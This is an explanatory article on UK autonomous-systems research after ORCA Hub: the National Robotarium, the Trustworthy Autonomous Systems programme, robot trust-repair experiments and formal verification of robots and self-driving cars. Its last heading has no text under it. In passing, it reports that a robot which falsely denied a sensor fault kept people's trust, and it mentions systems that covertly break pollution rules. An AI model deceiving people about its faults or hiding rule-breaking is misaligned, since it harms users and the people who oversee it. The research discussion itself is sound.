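# What followed ORCA Hub: the National Robotarium, the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme and the assurance of autonomous systems in the UK

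## ORCA Hub and the National Robotarium

ORCA Hub was a British research programme that developed robots to inspect, maintain and repair oil rigs, wind turbines, pipelines and other energy structures at sea. The name stands for Offshore Robotics for Certification of Assets. Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh led the programme from October 2017 to March 2022, with Imperial College London and the universities of Edinburgh, Oxford and Liverpool as partners. The National Robotarium, a centre for developing and testing robots, opened in Edinburgh in September 2022, six months after ORCA Hub's funding ended. Two of the same universities back it. The evidence that the Robotarium formally succeeded ORCA Hub is weak, although the timing and the shared universities make it look like a successor.

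### What the hub was for

The offshore energy industry wanted unstaffed fields that it could run and inspect from shore. The economic case appears in *UK Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Hub for Offshore Energy Asset Integrity Management*, the ORCA Hub grant record kept by the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The applicants expected oil to stay below $50 a barrel. Operators faced large bills for dismantling old North Sea platforms, offshore wind earned thin margins, and fewer graduates wanted to work in dangerous places at sea. Having fewer people offshore would save companies money and leave them fewer workers to keep safe.

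The headline budget was £36 million. According to the University of Edinburgh's *EPSRC RAI Hub Awards*, £14.6 million of it came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), over £18 million from industry and £3.6 million from the universities. The trade news site Offshore Energy put the EPSRC share slightly lower, at £14.3 million. Industry had therefore promised about half the total, but it seems to have contributed much less. UKRI later recorded a little over £6 million from industry in cash or in kind, across 78 research projects, studentships and supplies of equipment and data, with perhaps £1.5 million more under discussion. The promised and recorded figures may not count quite the same things.

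The first grant covered three and a half years. EPSRC then funded another year from March 2021, mostly for a £1.9 million project on robots stationed permanently at an offshore site. The University of Edinburgh's *UK Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Hub for Offshore Energy Asset Integrity Management* gives 31 March 2022 as the end of the university's share, and the extension grants ended the same month.

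Heriot-Watt worked on the underwater robots, Edinburgh and Oxford on the ground robots, and Imperial on the drones. The work reached real sites late in the programme. In September 2021 the Heriot-Watt team took an underwater vehicle to the energy company EDF's wind farm off Blyth, in north-east England. A person steered it between the ship and the foundations of several turbines, which it inspected by itself. In March 2022, in the programme's last weeks, Oxford researchers took a four-legged robot to a working Chevron lubricant plant in Ghent. They wanted it to climb industrial stairs, read gauges and move safely around forklift trucks and people. According to UKRI, this was the first use of the Oxford work in the kind of operating facility ORCA Hub was meant for.

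### Why certification, and what it takes

The "certification" in the name covers both offshore structures and the robots that inspect them. The structures need regular inspection so that their owners can show they are still sound. If a robot does the inspecting, somebody must also be satisfied that it will not damage the structure or hurt anyone, and that it looked where it was supposed to, since the certificate depends on its inspection. Distance makes this harder, because the operator may be many miles away on a slow or broken data link, with nobody on site to press a stop button. The company that runs the site and the regulator that oversees it both need reasons to trust the robot before it goes out.

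One of ORCA Hub's four research strands, "Robot and Asset Self-Certification", addressed this problem. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Centre wins £36M grant for research into robotics in offshore energy sector* describes the aim as guaranteeing safe operation, particularly where a robot uses software that learns, and predicting faults. A certificate is normally trusted because somebody else issues it, so the plan makes more sense as a division of labour than as literal self-certification. Robots and sensors would continuously gather evidence about their own condition and the structure's, and an outside body would decide what evidence is good enough.

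To see what such evidence might look like, suppose EDF's engineers must decide whether the Blyth vehicle may work unattended around a live turbine. They first need a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. As an illustration, it might require the vehicle to stay two metres from the steel, to stop and surface if it loses contact with the ship for a minute, and to report every patch its cameras missed. *Verification* means checking that the system meets its specification. Engineers can test the vehicle at sea or in simulation. They can also use *formal verification*, in which they build a mathematical model of the robot's decision-making and either prove that no sequence of events leads it to break a rule or have a computer check every state the model can reach. In *runtime verification*, a monitor compares the robot's behaviour with the specification during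 the dive and raises an alarm when the two differ.

Testing alone gives limited assurance because ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If a robot completes *n* independent dives without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) per dive. That bound is about 26% after ten dives. Lowering it to 1% takes roughly 300 dives without a failure, and the count restarts if the software changes. A successful week at Blyth is good evidence that autonomous inspection is feasible, which is all UKRI claims, but poor evidence about rare accidents.

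Formal verification can cover cases that tests miss, but its result holds only for the model. A proof that the vehicle never decides to go closer than two metres does not guarantee that distance if the sonar misjudges it. This is one reason to add a runtime monitor and to use probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a model is to reach a bad state, whereas ordinary model checking determines only whether it can. An ORCA researcher who sought a visiting fellowship at the University of York in 2019 thought that probabilistic model checking was a good technical fit for self-certification.

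*Assurance* means using evidence to justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably. Engineers often set out this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The grants that UKRI lists as following from ORCA Hub include £400,000 from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government research body, for a safety argument covering underwater vehicles that use machine learning.

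ORCA Hub planned to work with Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships and offshore structures, on standards and formal requirements for self-certification. Seventy-five people from universities, industry and funding bodies attended a certification workshop in 2018, and regulators joined a second workshop in 2021 to discuss the barriers to remote inspection by robot. ORCA Hub also wrote a white paper on verification with the Offshore Renewable Energy Catapult, a publicly funded technology centre. This was useful groundwork, but the only results that UKRI lists for the collaboration with Lloyd's Register are professional advice and attendance at meetings and events. Researchers report these results themselves and have every incentive to include a standard, so the collaboration probably didn't produce one.

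### The sister hubs and the verification group

ORCA Hub was one of four robotics hubs that the government announced in November 2017. The announcement, *Robotics and AI* (2017), gave them £44.5 million of public money, with a further £51.6 million to come from commercial and international partners. RAIN (Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear) received £12 million for work on decommissioning, radioactive waste, fusion and new power stations, according to the University of Manchester's *Manchester leading the way in robotics and AI for nuclear industry* (2017). FAIR-SPACE (Future AI and Robotics for Space), led by the University of Surrey, received a grant of £7.95 million, according to Imperial College London's *Fair-Space overview*. The fourth hub, led by the University of Birmingham, also worked on nuclear robotics.

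Michael Fisher, a computer scientist then at Liverpool, led a team that joined ORCA Hub, RAIN and FAIR-SPACE but not the Birmingham hub. The team, which included Louise Dennis and Clare Dixon, specialised in autonomous systems whose behaviour engineers can verify. Fisher's group, the Autonomy and Verification Network, says its research "cuts across all three hubs". That is technically plausible. A contaminated cell at a nuclear site, the foot of a wind turbine and the surface of another planet have little in common physically, but in each of them a person cannot easily step in when the robot makes a bad decision. The methods of checking a robot against its specification can largely stay the same even though the specification changes with the setting.

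It was a small part of the whole, though. The University of Liverpool's *Major funding to develop robots for extreme environments* gives an expected total of a little over £2 million from the three hubs, roughly a twentieth of the public money for all four. Verification also seems to have been fairly separate from the work on robots that went to sea. The software that UKRI lists for ORCA Hub includes a "rational agent" for an unmanned aircraft, a program that chooses its actions by reasoning from explicit beliefs and goals. Such a program suits formal verification because engineers can examine the reasons for a choice as well as the choice itself. The researchers used it in a simulated inspection of offshore structures. The entry for the Blyth trial describes autonomy at sea but mentions no formal verification.

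### The National Robotarium

The Robotarium reportedly cost £22.4 million, and its remit is much wider than energy. The University of Edinburgh's *Professor Helen Hastie appointed the new Head of School of Informatics* (2023) describes it as a joint initiative of Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh, a centre for developing and testing robots and autonomous systems that address "industrial and societal challenges". In its Assisted Living Lab, researchers planned to test whether robots could help people who need care to live independently for longer, and how they could support carers. Thusha Rajendran, a psychologist who works there, described it in *Robo future*, an article for Heriot-Watt's magazine, as both a physical "test-bed" for robots and AI and a place where people can ask what they want robots for.

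A test site of this kind matters for assurance because it provides a stage between simulation and the open sea. Researchers can repeat a trial under controlled conditions, with people in the room, and can let the robot fail. The results still have to hold in the real setting, and a laboratory flat is probably more like a real flat than any indoor space is like the North Sea in winter.

### Successor or neighbour?

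Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh jointly run the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, which led ORCA Hub. UKRI's *EPSRC Centre for Doctoral Training in Robotics and Autonomous Systems (CDT-RAS)* lists the National Robotarium among the Edinburgh centre's facilities. ORCA Hub and the Robotarium also both deal with robots that must work in places people would rather avoid.

Helen Hastie, who studies how people and robots communicate, is the most visible personal link between ORCA Hub and the Robotarium. She completed a doctorate at Edinburgh in 2000 and worked at AT&T and Lockheed Martin before joining Heriot-Watt in 2009. In ORCA Hub she worked on a system that let operators question a remote vehicle by speech or text and get an explanation of what it was doing. She later led the Trust Node, a £3 million project on trust between people and robots, which FutureScot reported as part of the national Trustworthy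 Autonomous Systems programme. She also became joint academic lead of the Robotarium.

In July 2022, a few months after ORCA Hub's funding had ended, Hastie wrote a newspaper column, *Why teaching robots and humans to trust each other is essential*. It says, in the present tense, that ORCA technology is helping to develop autonomous systems for inspecting and maintaining renewable energy sites, and adds that operators still need reassurance that robots are competent, especially underwater. This is decent evidence that the technology outlived the grant. UKRI's list of three companies that came out of ORCA Hub gives some further support. One of them, Frontier Robotics, was founded in 2023, makes software for automated marine inspection and works with the survey company Fugro on wind farms. However, the column does not place any of the offshore work at the Robotarium, and the only Robotarium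 project it mentions is the Assisted Living Lab.

The evidence connecting ORCA Hub with the National Robotarium is that they share the same two universities, some of the same people and an interest in hazardous work. A formal succession would normally leave stronger evidence, such as the transfer of a grant, staff or equipment, or a founding document that names the predecessor. What followed RAIN comes closer to that. When Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England, set up a centre of expertise in robotics and AI, it turned to a consortium led by Manchester whose members had all belonged to RAIN. In its announcement, the University of Manchester cited that shared history as a reason for confidence in them. The Robotarium's name is also evidence against a simple line of descent from ORCA Hub, because a human-robot interaction laboratory called the Robotarium was already hosting visits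 from companies in 2017, the year ORCA Hub began.

The Offshore Low Touch Energy Robotics and Autonomous Systems project is a better candidate than the Robotarium for a direct continuation of ORCA Hub's work, at least on certification. In 2022 ORCA Hub joined the Offshore Renewable Energy Catapult and the Net Zero Technology Centre, an Aberdeen body that grew out of the oil and gas industry, in this £4 million project, with money from the Scottish Government. The plan was to pool data from robots working offshore and to develop shared standards, certification, testing and skills. UKRI names ORCA Hub as a partner in the project, a kind of documentary link that the Robotarium lacks.

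The personal link has since weakened too. In May 2023 the University of Edinburgh named Hastie as the next head of its School of Informatics, and she was due to start on 7 August. Edinburgh is one of the two universities behind the Robotarium, but the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' page *Prof. Helen Hastie* now lists academic co-lead among her previous roles.

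## The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme was a £33 million UKRI effort to work out how to build trustworthy autonomous systems and get people to trust them. It ran from 2020 to 2024, overlapping with the end of ORCA Hub for its first year and a half. Its scope was much wider than robots in dangerous places. UKRI used "autonomous systems" for anything from software algorithms to robots that could make independent decisions, and the researchers worked on self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and care at home.

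### The Hub and the Nodes

The programme had a coordinating Hub and six research projects called Nodes, each addressing one aspect of trustworthiness. The University of Southampton led the Hub, with the University of Nottingham and King's College London as partners. The University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the Hub had a budget of £12 million and more than 60 partner organisations, including BAE Systems, the BBC and Shell.

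| Node | Leader at launch | University |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Governance and Regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster |
| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi | Leicester |

The original plan had a seventh Node, on responsibility. However, *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems projects*, Controls, Drives and Automation's reprint of the launch announcement from 5 November 2020, lists only six. UKRI (2021) then offered £3 million for up to four smaller projects on responsibility, and three won funding, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project*. This £3 million, the £12 million for the Hub and just over £3 million for each of the six Nodes account for the programme's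 £33 million.

The Hub's grant ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, according to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*. The Nodes had shorter grants. The Security Node's ran from 1 November 2020 to 30 April 2024, according to Cranfield University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security*. The programme presented its work at a showcase in London on 5 and 6 March 2024, shortly before the Node grants ended. The TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024) lists exhibits including robotic wheelchairs, a triage system for hospital emergency departments and a jazz quartet with three AI players.

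### Did ORCA Hub influence it?

UKRI traces the programme to the Big Ideas initiative at EPSRC, the research council that also funded ORCA Hub. UKRI's launch announcement does not mention ORCA Hub, which alone proves little because funders seldom list the earlier projects that shaped a new one. Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *ECR Staff to lead Research Nodes* does not mention it either. This omission is more telling, because the centre had led ORCA Hub and had just won two of the six Nodes, so it had good reason to advertise a connection.

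The programme shared people and places with ORCA Hub and the National Robotarium. Hastie ran the Trust Node from Heriot-Watt, and Robotics and Innovation's *UK consortium to explore trust in autonomous systems* named the National Robotarium as the site of the research. Ramamoorthy ran Governance and Regulation from Edinburgh, with Andrew Ireland of Heriot-Watt as a co-investigator. Michael Fisher joined the Verifiability Node. The programme also took up some of ORCA Hub's problems. FutureScot's report on the launch of the Trust Node gave drone inspection of offshore wind farms as its example of a setting where autonomous systems struggle.

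Offshore work does not seem to have been a large part of the programme, though. The energy and environment session at the 2024 showcase had talks on route planning for electric cars, carbon budgets for citizens, the resources autonomous systems consume, and forest protection. No talk or exhibit had offshore inspection in its title. Most likely, some of the same researchers won money from a new and broader fund and brought a few of their old examples. A planning paper from the Big Ideas initiative could still show that ORCA Hub's experience shaped the programme's design.

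### Rules that assume a person in charge

The Governance and Regulation Node came closest to ORCA Hub's interest in certification. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020) uses an aircraft autopilot to explain the regulatory problem. The autopilot can fly the plane, but the rules depend on a pilot who anticipates trouble and can take control at any time. Without the pilot, it is hard to say who should have prevented an accident and who is liable for it. The same difficulty arises when an underwater robot's data link breaks.

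The Node planned a new framework for certifying such systems, with software tools for developers and regulators, and trials in mobile robotics and in health and social care. Its partners included the Civil Aviation Authority and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, so some of the framework's future users were involved from the start. Heriot-Watt University's *High-integrity software-intensive systems*, which describes Ireland's part, presents "co-evolving regulation" as central to the project, meaning that rules should develop alongside the technology. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* lists a shorter certification process among the hoped-for effects.

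There is little evidence that the Node achieved these ambitions. At the 2024 showcase, Ramamoorthy sat on a panel with officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Military Aviation Authority. The Node had evidently reached regulators, but the panel doesn't show that it changed how they certify systems.

### The Trust Node

A robot is trustworthy if its makers and operators have ensured that it does its job and avoids harm. Trust is a person's attitude towards the robot, and it may not match the robot's trustworthiness. People lose the benefits of a competent robot if they distrust it, and they may get hurt if they trust an incompetent one.

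The Trust Node mainly studied trust as an attitude, and aimed to learn how to establish, maintain and repair it between people and autonomous systems. Hastie thought this was especially hard because a person and a machine may understand the task and their surroundings differently. The Node's researchers wanted systems to learn to predict when people tend to lose trust unnecessarily, and to adapt that prediction to the person and the setting. Heriot-Watt University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* gives the total award as £3.8 million, not the £3 million reported elsewhere. The larger figure may include the universities' own contributions, as ORCA Hub's headline budget did.

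In the 2022 newspaper column, Hastie described one of the Node's basic tests, in which a robot mistakenly gives somebody a wrong direction in a maze and must then judge whether it has lost the person's trust and how to win it back. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (Romeo, Torre and colleagues, 2025) reports a maze experiment run in Stockholm and partly funded by the Node. It is unclear whether this is the test Hastie described.

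The researchers first asked 50 people online what a robot should do after such a mistake. The three most popular answers were to explain the failure, to promise to do better and to deny fault, all ahead of apologising. They then built a maze from fabric sheets in a small room and put a humanoid robot called Pepper inside. Each of 60 participants sat next door with a video feed from the robot. At every junction the robot recommended a direction and the participant chose one. Participants who found a hidden "treasure" and got the robot out before its battery supposedly ran down earned a second supermarket voucher.

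At fixed points, including the first junction, the robot's advice led to a dead end. It then blamed its sensors, promised to navigate better next time, or insisted that its sensors had been right. It spoke in either its standard child-like voice or a more natural adult one. Combining the three responses with the two voices gave six groups of ten people. A researcher steered the robot from out of sight.

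People accepted about 85% of the robot's recommendations and followed it about as often after its second mistake as before. Afterwards, 53 of the 60 said it had regained their trust. None of the three responses worked clearly better than the others, although people decided about a quarter of a second faster with the robot that explained itself than with the one that denied fault.

Romeo and colleagues also report that people followed the natural voice more often, but their counts don't support this as a general claim. People accepted 85% of recommendations in both the standard voice (450 of 528) and the natural one (448 of 526). The natural voice did better when the robot denied its mistakes (90% against 81%) and worse when it made promises (79% against 87%). Any effect of the voice therefore depended on what the robot said, and with ten people in each group the finding needs repeating.

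The study also doesn't show that the repairs worked, because every group heard one, so there is no comparison with a robot that took a wrong turn and carried on without one. People may have kept following the robot because most of its advice was good or, as the researchers suggest, because a dead end in a fabric maze had little consequence for them. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation. Participants watched videos of a robot moving objects and, after each video, bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Later successes restored the robot's perceived reliability after a failure, without any apology.

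A robot that wrongly denied that its sensors were faulty kept people's cooperation about as well as one that admitted a fault. If this held in riskier settings, a manufacturer could restore trust in a faulty robot without repairing it.

Birthe Nesset, a doctoral student supervised by Hastie, Rajendran and Romeo at Heriot-Watt, studied repeated failure in two linked experiments. In the first, *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023), people online saw a robot whose words did not match its non-verbal signals, much like a person who says "left" and points right. The robot then apologised, in some versions adding a warning or a promise. The mismatches lowered trust, and a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost significantly more trust than one that gave a general apology.

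The second experiment, *Broken Trust* (2024), replaced the robot with a human actor. Trust fell when the actor first failed, but it did not fall significantly further when the actor failed again, whatever the actor said. With the robot, what it said had affected trust after the repeated failure. People may be stricter about a robot's promises than a person's. However, the robot results came from the earlier study, so differences between the two sets of participants could explain some of the gap.

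*Building and breaking trust* (Nesset, 2025), the finished thesis, adds three more studies. Two concern artificial "trust", including whether trust between people and robots can be transactional. The third compares ways of measuring trust, which matters because the choice of measure can change a study's result. In the Stockholm maze, the group that rated the robot highest was not the group that followed it most.

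Trust repair may also have a limit. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported a University of Michigan experiment in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three mistakes. The maze results are compatible with this, since only nine of the 60 people encountered three or more mistakes. For somebody running an offshore site, the most useful lesson is probably Nesset's, that a robot should not promise anything its engineers cannot guarantee.

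### Why the specification comes first

Engineers can only guarantee what they have specified precisely, and *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) explains why precise specifications are hard to write for autonomous systems. The paper came out of a workshop at the programme's September 2021 meeting, with researchers from all parts of it.

Proofs, tests and runtime monitors all check a system against its specification, so all three require one. If nobody has specified how close an inspection robot may go to a turbine, a hundred uneventful dives cannot show that it kept a safe distance.

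Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code illustrates the problem. It tells a driver who has started overtaking to "move back to the left as soon as you can" without cutting in. Instructors teach learners what this means by talking through special cases, and the driving test checks that learners interpret it in much the same way, but a computer needs a condition that it can measure.

Suppose engineers let a self-driving car move back after overtaking once the gap behind it reaches *vτ*, where *v* is the overtaken car's speed and *τ* is a time they choose. If the overtaken car is doing 70 mph and *τ* is two seconds, the gap must reach about 63 metres. A car travelling 5 mph faster takes 28 seconds to open that gap, which hardly seems to meet Rule 163's instruction to move back "as soon as you can". Reducing *τ* to half a second cuts the wait to seven seconds, but many drivers would consider a 16-metre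 gap at that speed cutting in. The rule gives no number that would settle the choice. If the other driver speeds up, the gap may never open, so the engineers also have to state what they assume about other people's driving.

Driving is only one of the paper's cases. It sets out ten challenges for autonomous systems in general:

1. Engineers need to describe how people will behave around a system. In an emergency, for instance, people's willingness to help depends partly on which groups they identify with, and it is unclear how to represent that in software.
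2. Some systems must adapt to one person over time. A mobility device for a disabled child has to change the help it gives as the child develops.
3. Current standards mostly expect complete requirements before a system enters service. They do not suit a drone whose flight controller learns from experience, which would need certification that continues during operation.
4. Designers should make systems easy to verify, with specifications that make sense to experts in the field and that also allow rigorous analysis.
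5. Security has a social side. Encryption can protect the data that rescue agencies share in a disaster, but the agencies must also trust one another.
6. A written requirement may miss what people really wanted. If the task is to match a radiologist's judgements, a system might do so for the wrong reasons.
7. Designers have to plan explanations from the start, because audiences differ. A refused loan applicant wants to know what to change, while a regulator wants to know whether the lender complied with the rules.
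8. Specifications themselves have to change as surroundings, requirements and public trust change, and engineers need better ways to see what each revision does to the whole system.
9. Every specification leaves something out.
10. Requirements conflict. In a crowded market square, the safest self-driving car waits until the way is completely clear, and may hardly move. One that creeps forward makes progress at some cost in safety.

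The paper illustrates the ninth challenge, which is easy to underestimate, with a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. When engineers gave this requirement to a program that builds controllers automatically, the program reported that no such robot was possible, because nothing in the specification prevented the walls from moving into the robot. The engineers had to add that walls stay still, which a person would have assumed. The two-metre rule imagined earlier for the underwater vehicle at Blyth has a similar gap, since no vehicle can keep its distance against a current of unlimited strength. Its engineers would have to specify the strongest current it must withstand, and the proof would not hold in anything stronger.

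The third challenge has outside support. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), a review of research and standards, found few standards dealing directly with autonomous systems, although many frameworks and drafts were in development.

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* is a research agenda that deliberately leaves the mathematical form of specifications for later. An engineer who has to certify a robot would find mostly open questions in it. Still, it identifies a limit that better proof tools will not remove. Someone must choose the trade-off between safety and progress before a proof can show that a car obeys it.

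### From robots to AI in general

Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, the Southampton computer scientist who directed the TAS Hub, went on to lead Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a £31 million, four-year programme that began in 2023. RAi UK also kept the same lead university. The succession from TAS to RAi UK is much better documented than the one from ORCA Hub to TAS. Bashar Nuseibeh, who co-wrote *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, became RAi UK's research chair in July 2025. RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a joint white paper that draws explicitly on lessons from the TAS programme.

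The subject matter had moved, however, and none of RAi UK's three main projects is about robots. The University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024) describes the projects, which received about £3.5 million each. One deals with AI in policing and the courts, and another with the weaknesses of large language models in medicine and law. The third, led from Glasgow, is building tools that let people with no background in AI audit AI systems.

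This was partly a change of emphasis, because the TAS programme had always included software. When the Hub launched in 2020, Ramchurn's examples were a self-driving car on the school run and a virus-tracing app. But physical systems and software need rather different assurance. ORCA Hub's difficulty was that nobody would be near the robot to stop it. In a court or a hospital, people are nearby, and the danger is that they act on an output they cannot check. Marion Oswald, who leads the policing project, warned that an AI tool's output can have life-changing effects in a different part of the justice system from the one that supplied its inputs. A fair summary of a court case is also much harder to specify than a distance from a turbine, which is a good reason to invest in audits by people who know the field.

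Robotics remained a small part of the new programme, RAi UK. Its 2025 portfolio includes a study of robot autonomy in public, listed under transport. Its next annual meeting was to focus on AI in critical national infrastructure, which includes energy, so the programme could return to the kind of site that ORCA Hub was set up to serve.

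## Where the verification researchers went and what they built

While Responsible AI UK turned towards software, the verification researchers from ORCA Hub, RAIN and FAIR-SPACE kept working on robots, though most had moved to other universities. Michael Fisher was still at Liverpool in 2019, when he won a Royal Academy of Engineering Chair in Emerging Technologies, which the University of Liverpool's *Professor Michael Fisher awarded prestigious Chair in Emerging Technologies* values at £1.3 million. The chair runs until 2029, and Fisher now holds it at Manchester. The University of Manchester lists an honorary Liverpool post for him from 2020 to 2023. Such posts usually go to people whose main job is elsewhere, so he had probably moved before 2021.

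### From one laboratory to four universities

Fisher's group at Liverpool was the Autonomy and Verification Lab. As members left for other jobs, they turned it into the Autonomy and Verification Network to keep working together. It now covers Manchester, Nottingham, Aberdeen, and Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy. Louise Dennis leads the Manchester group, whose members include Fisher, Clare Dixon and Marie Farrell, according to the University of Manchester's *Autonomy and verification*.

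*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) presents a way of verifying robots built from many software modules. All six authors worked at Liverpool when they began the research in 2018. By the August 2026 version, three were at Manchester and the others were at Nottingham, Aberdeen and Modena. They credit the ORCA Hub, RAIN and FAIR-SPACE grants, and then the grant for the TAS programme's Verifiability Node. This is good evidence that ORCA Hub's money contributed to later research, which an overlap in people alone would not show. It doesn't show that every author was an ORCA researcher. Luckcuck, for instance, describes the hub work at Liverpool and Manchester as work for RAIN.

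This line of research predates ORCA Hub. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* described the basic method in 2013, four years before the hub began. The three hubs funded part of a programme that was already under way.

### Isolating the decisions

The researchers start by separating the software that makes high-level decisions from the software that controls the machine. In a self-driving car, the control system steers and holds the speed, while a program called a rational agent decides whether to overtake. ORCA Hub tried this kind of program on a simulated aircraft. Another layer turns sensor readings into simple statements, such as "there is a car ahead in the left lane", which the agent stores as beliefs. The agent also has explicit goals and a set of plans for reaching them.

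Engineers then write the rules that the agent must follow. A model checker, a program that searches the model's states, prints any sequence of decisions that breaks a rule. Cameras, motors and components that learn from data are harder to check this way, so engineers test and simulate them, and monitor them while the robot runs.

The 2013 work applied this method to a car's cruise control. Other researchers had already verified that a car was safe if its controller kept within certain limits, so the new work only had to check that the agent respected those limits. It showed that the agent accelerated only when it believed it was a safe distance from the car in front, and that its extra goals, such as overtaking, did not lead it to break the limits.

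Engineers may want to check more than safety. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) distinguish *reliability*, whether a system works dependably, from *beneficiality*, whether it makes its decisions for its user's benefit. Their example is the robot in *The Terminator*, which people would prefer to be unreliable because it intends to hurt them. They also mention real systems that covertly pollute more than the law allows. Testers might never catch such a system polluting, but an engineer who can read an agent's goals has a better chance of finding the problem.

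Somebody still has to specify what counts as a benefit, and to whom. A car that cheats on emissions, for example, may suit its owner. A model checker can prove that an agent follows the rules its engineers wrote, but not that those rules are the right ones. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Michael Fisher* therefore overstates what formal proof can do when it describes proof that a system "will always make the safest and most ethical decisions".

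### A car at a road junction

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, worked with rules 170 to 172 of the UK Highway Code. These tell drivers to watch for pedestrians, to obey stop and give-way signs, and to enter a junction only when there is a safe gap. The researchers first translated the rules into temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. With shorter names, part of their version of Rule 170 is:

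□((watching ∧ ¬crossing ∧ gap) → ((gap ∧ ¬crossing) U enter))

Here □ means "always", ¬ "not", ∧ "and", → "implies" and U "until". At all times, if the car is watching, nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, then the gap must last and nobody may cross until the car enters.

Taken literally, this rule also constrains pedestrians. If somebody steps into the road after the car has looked, the formula is false even if the car waits. The warehouse specification that did not require the walls to stay still had a similar fault, since whether the robot met it also depended on something outside the robot's control. A rule for the car alone would be □(enter → (gap ∧ ¬crossing)), meaning the car enters only if there is a gap and nobody is crossing. Most of the properties the researchers later checked on their program have this form, so the slip probably did little harm.

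They checked the car's behaviour at two levels. At the design level, they modelled the car, the junction, the sign, the road users and the gap as five *timed automata*, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. The model checker UPPAAL verified 18 properties of this design, with up to three road users. The Highway Code gives no time limits for the clocks, such as how long the car looks before it moves, so the researchers chose their own. They concluded that these limits were reasonable enough to recommend for a digital Highway Code. That goes too far, because the check shows only that the limits work within the model, and a real junction might need quite different ones.

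They also wrote the agent as a working program. It approaches the junction, reads the sign and looks for road users. If somebody is crossing, it waits and looks again. Once the road is clear, it enters when it finds a safe gap. A second model checker, AJPF, verified 12 more properties of the program itself in a simulated junction, each in six to ten seconds. One property was that the car never enters while it believes a road user is in the way. The check also records which rules the agent applied and when, and this record could help investigators after an accident.

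That property depends on what the car believes, so if the camera misses a cyclist, the car can drive straight at the cyclist and still satisfy all 30 properties. The simulated junction had only nine squares, because model checking becomes impractical as the grid grows. The study also left out speed, steering and collision avoidance, as well as 11 of the Highway Code's 14 junction rules.

Alves and colleagues list most of these limits themselves. They had studied collision avoidance elsewhere, and they expected the other junction rules to need much the same treatment. They don't claim their properties cover everything, but they believe reliable, law-abiding vehicles will need checks of this kind. This is a reasonable defence of a proof of concept, though it leaves much of the car to be checked by other methods.

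### Proofs and the real world

A proof about a model may not hold for the machine, because the two can differ. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robotic arm for catching space debris. The team wrote 20 requirements and combined proofs with runtime monitors, in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors could detect faults that the team introduced deliberately, but some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limitations of the real hardware.

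Making the model more realistic may make it too big to check. Some of the Liverpool researchers had this problem with an inspection rover. One tool could not verify the rover's route planner on grids larger than four squares by four. They switched to a method of proof that worked for a grid of any size, but they had to simplify the planner to use it, possibly losing some accuracy.

The researchers combine methods with different weaknesses. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) sets out the idea, using the example of a robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot should hand over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. A model checker can cover every state of a simplified handover, while simulation covers only a sample of states but usually in more physical detail. Experiments use the real robot, but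 safety and ethics restrict what researchers can try on people. The team used the results of each method to correct the models and requirements behind the others.

Luckcuck and colleagues divide the work more systematically by giving each important module a *contract*, which guarantees a stated property of the module's outputs if its inputs satisfy a stated assumption. When one module's guarantee implies the next module's assumption, engineers can join the contracts and derive a property of the whole robot.

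Suppose the camera software at the junction has a contract that guarantees it will report everybody within 30 metres. The agent's contract assumes that the reports are accurate and guarantees that the agent will wait for anybody reported. Together, the contracts imply that the car decides to wait for everybody within 30 metres. A model checker can prove the agent's contract, but the camera's contract needs testing. If tests show that the camera misses one person in a thousand, the car will fail to wait for roughly one person in a thousand for that reason alone, even if the agent's contract has been proved.

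A tool called VANDA turns the contracts into runtime monitors, which act as a safety net if something breaks a contract in use. The researchers applied the whole approach to a rover that others had designed to inspect a nuclear store. Engineers can choose how to verify each module, and the link between a contract and the chosen verification method can be informal. This makes the approach practical, but the final safety argument then rests partly on engineering judgement. Runtime monitors can also share the robot's blind spots, so one that relies on the agent's camera will miss the same cyclist.

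### What the Verifiability Node delivered

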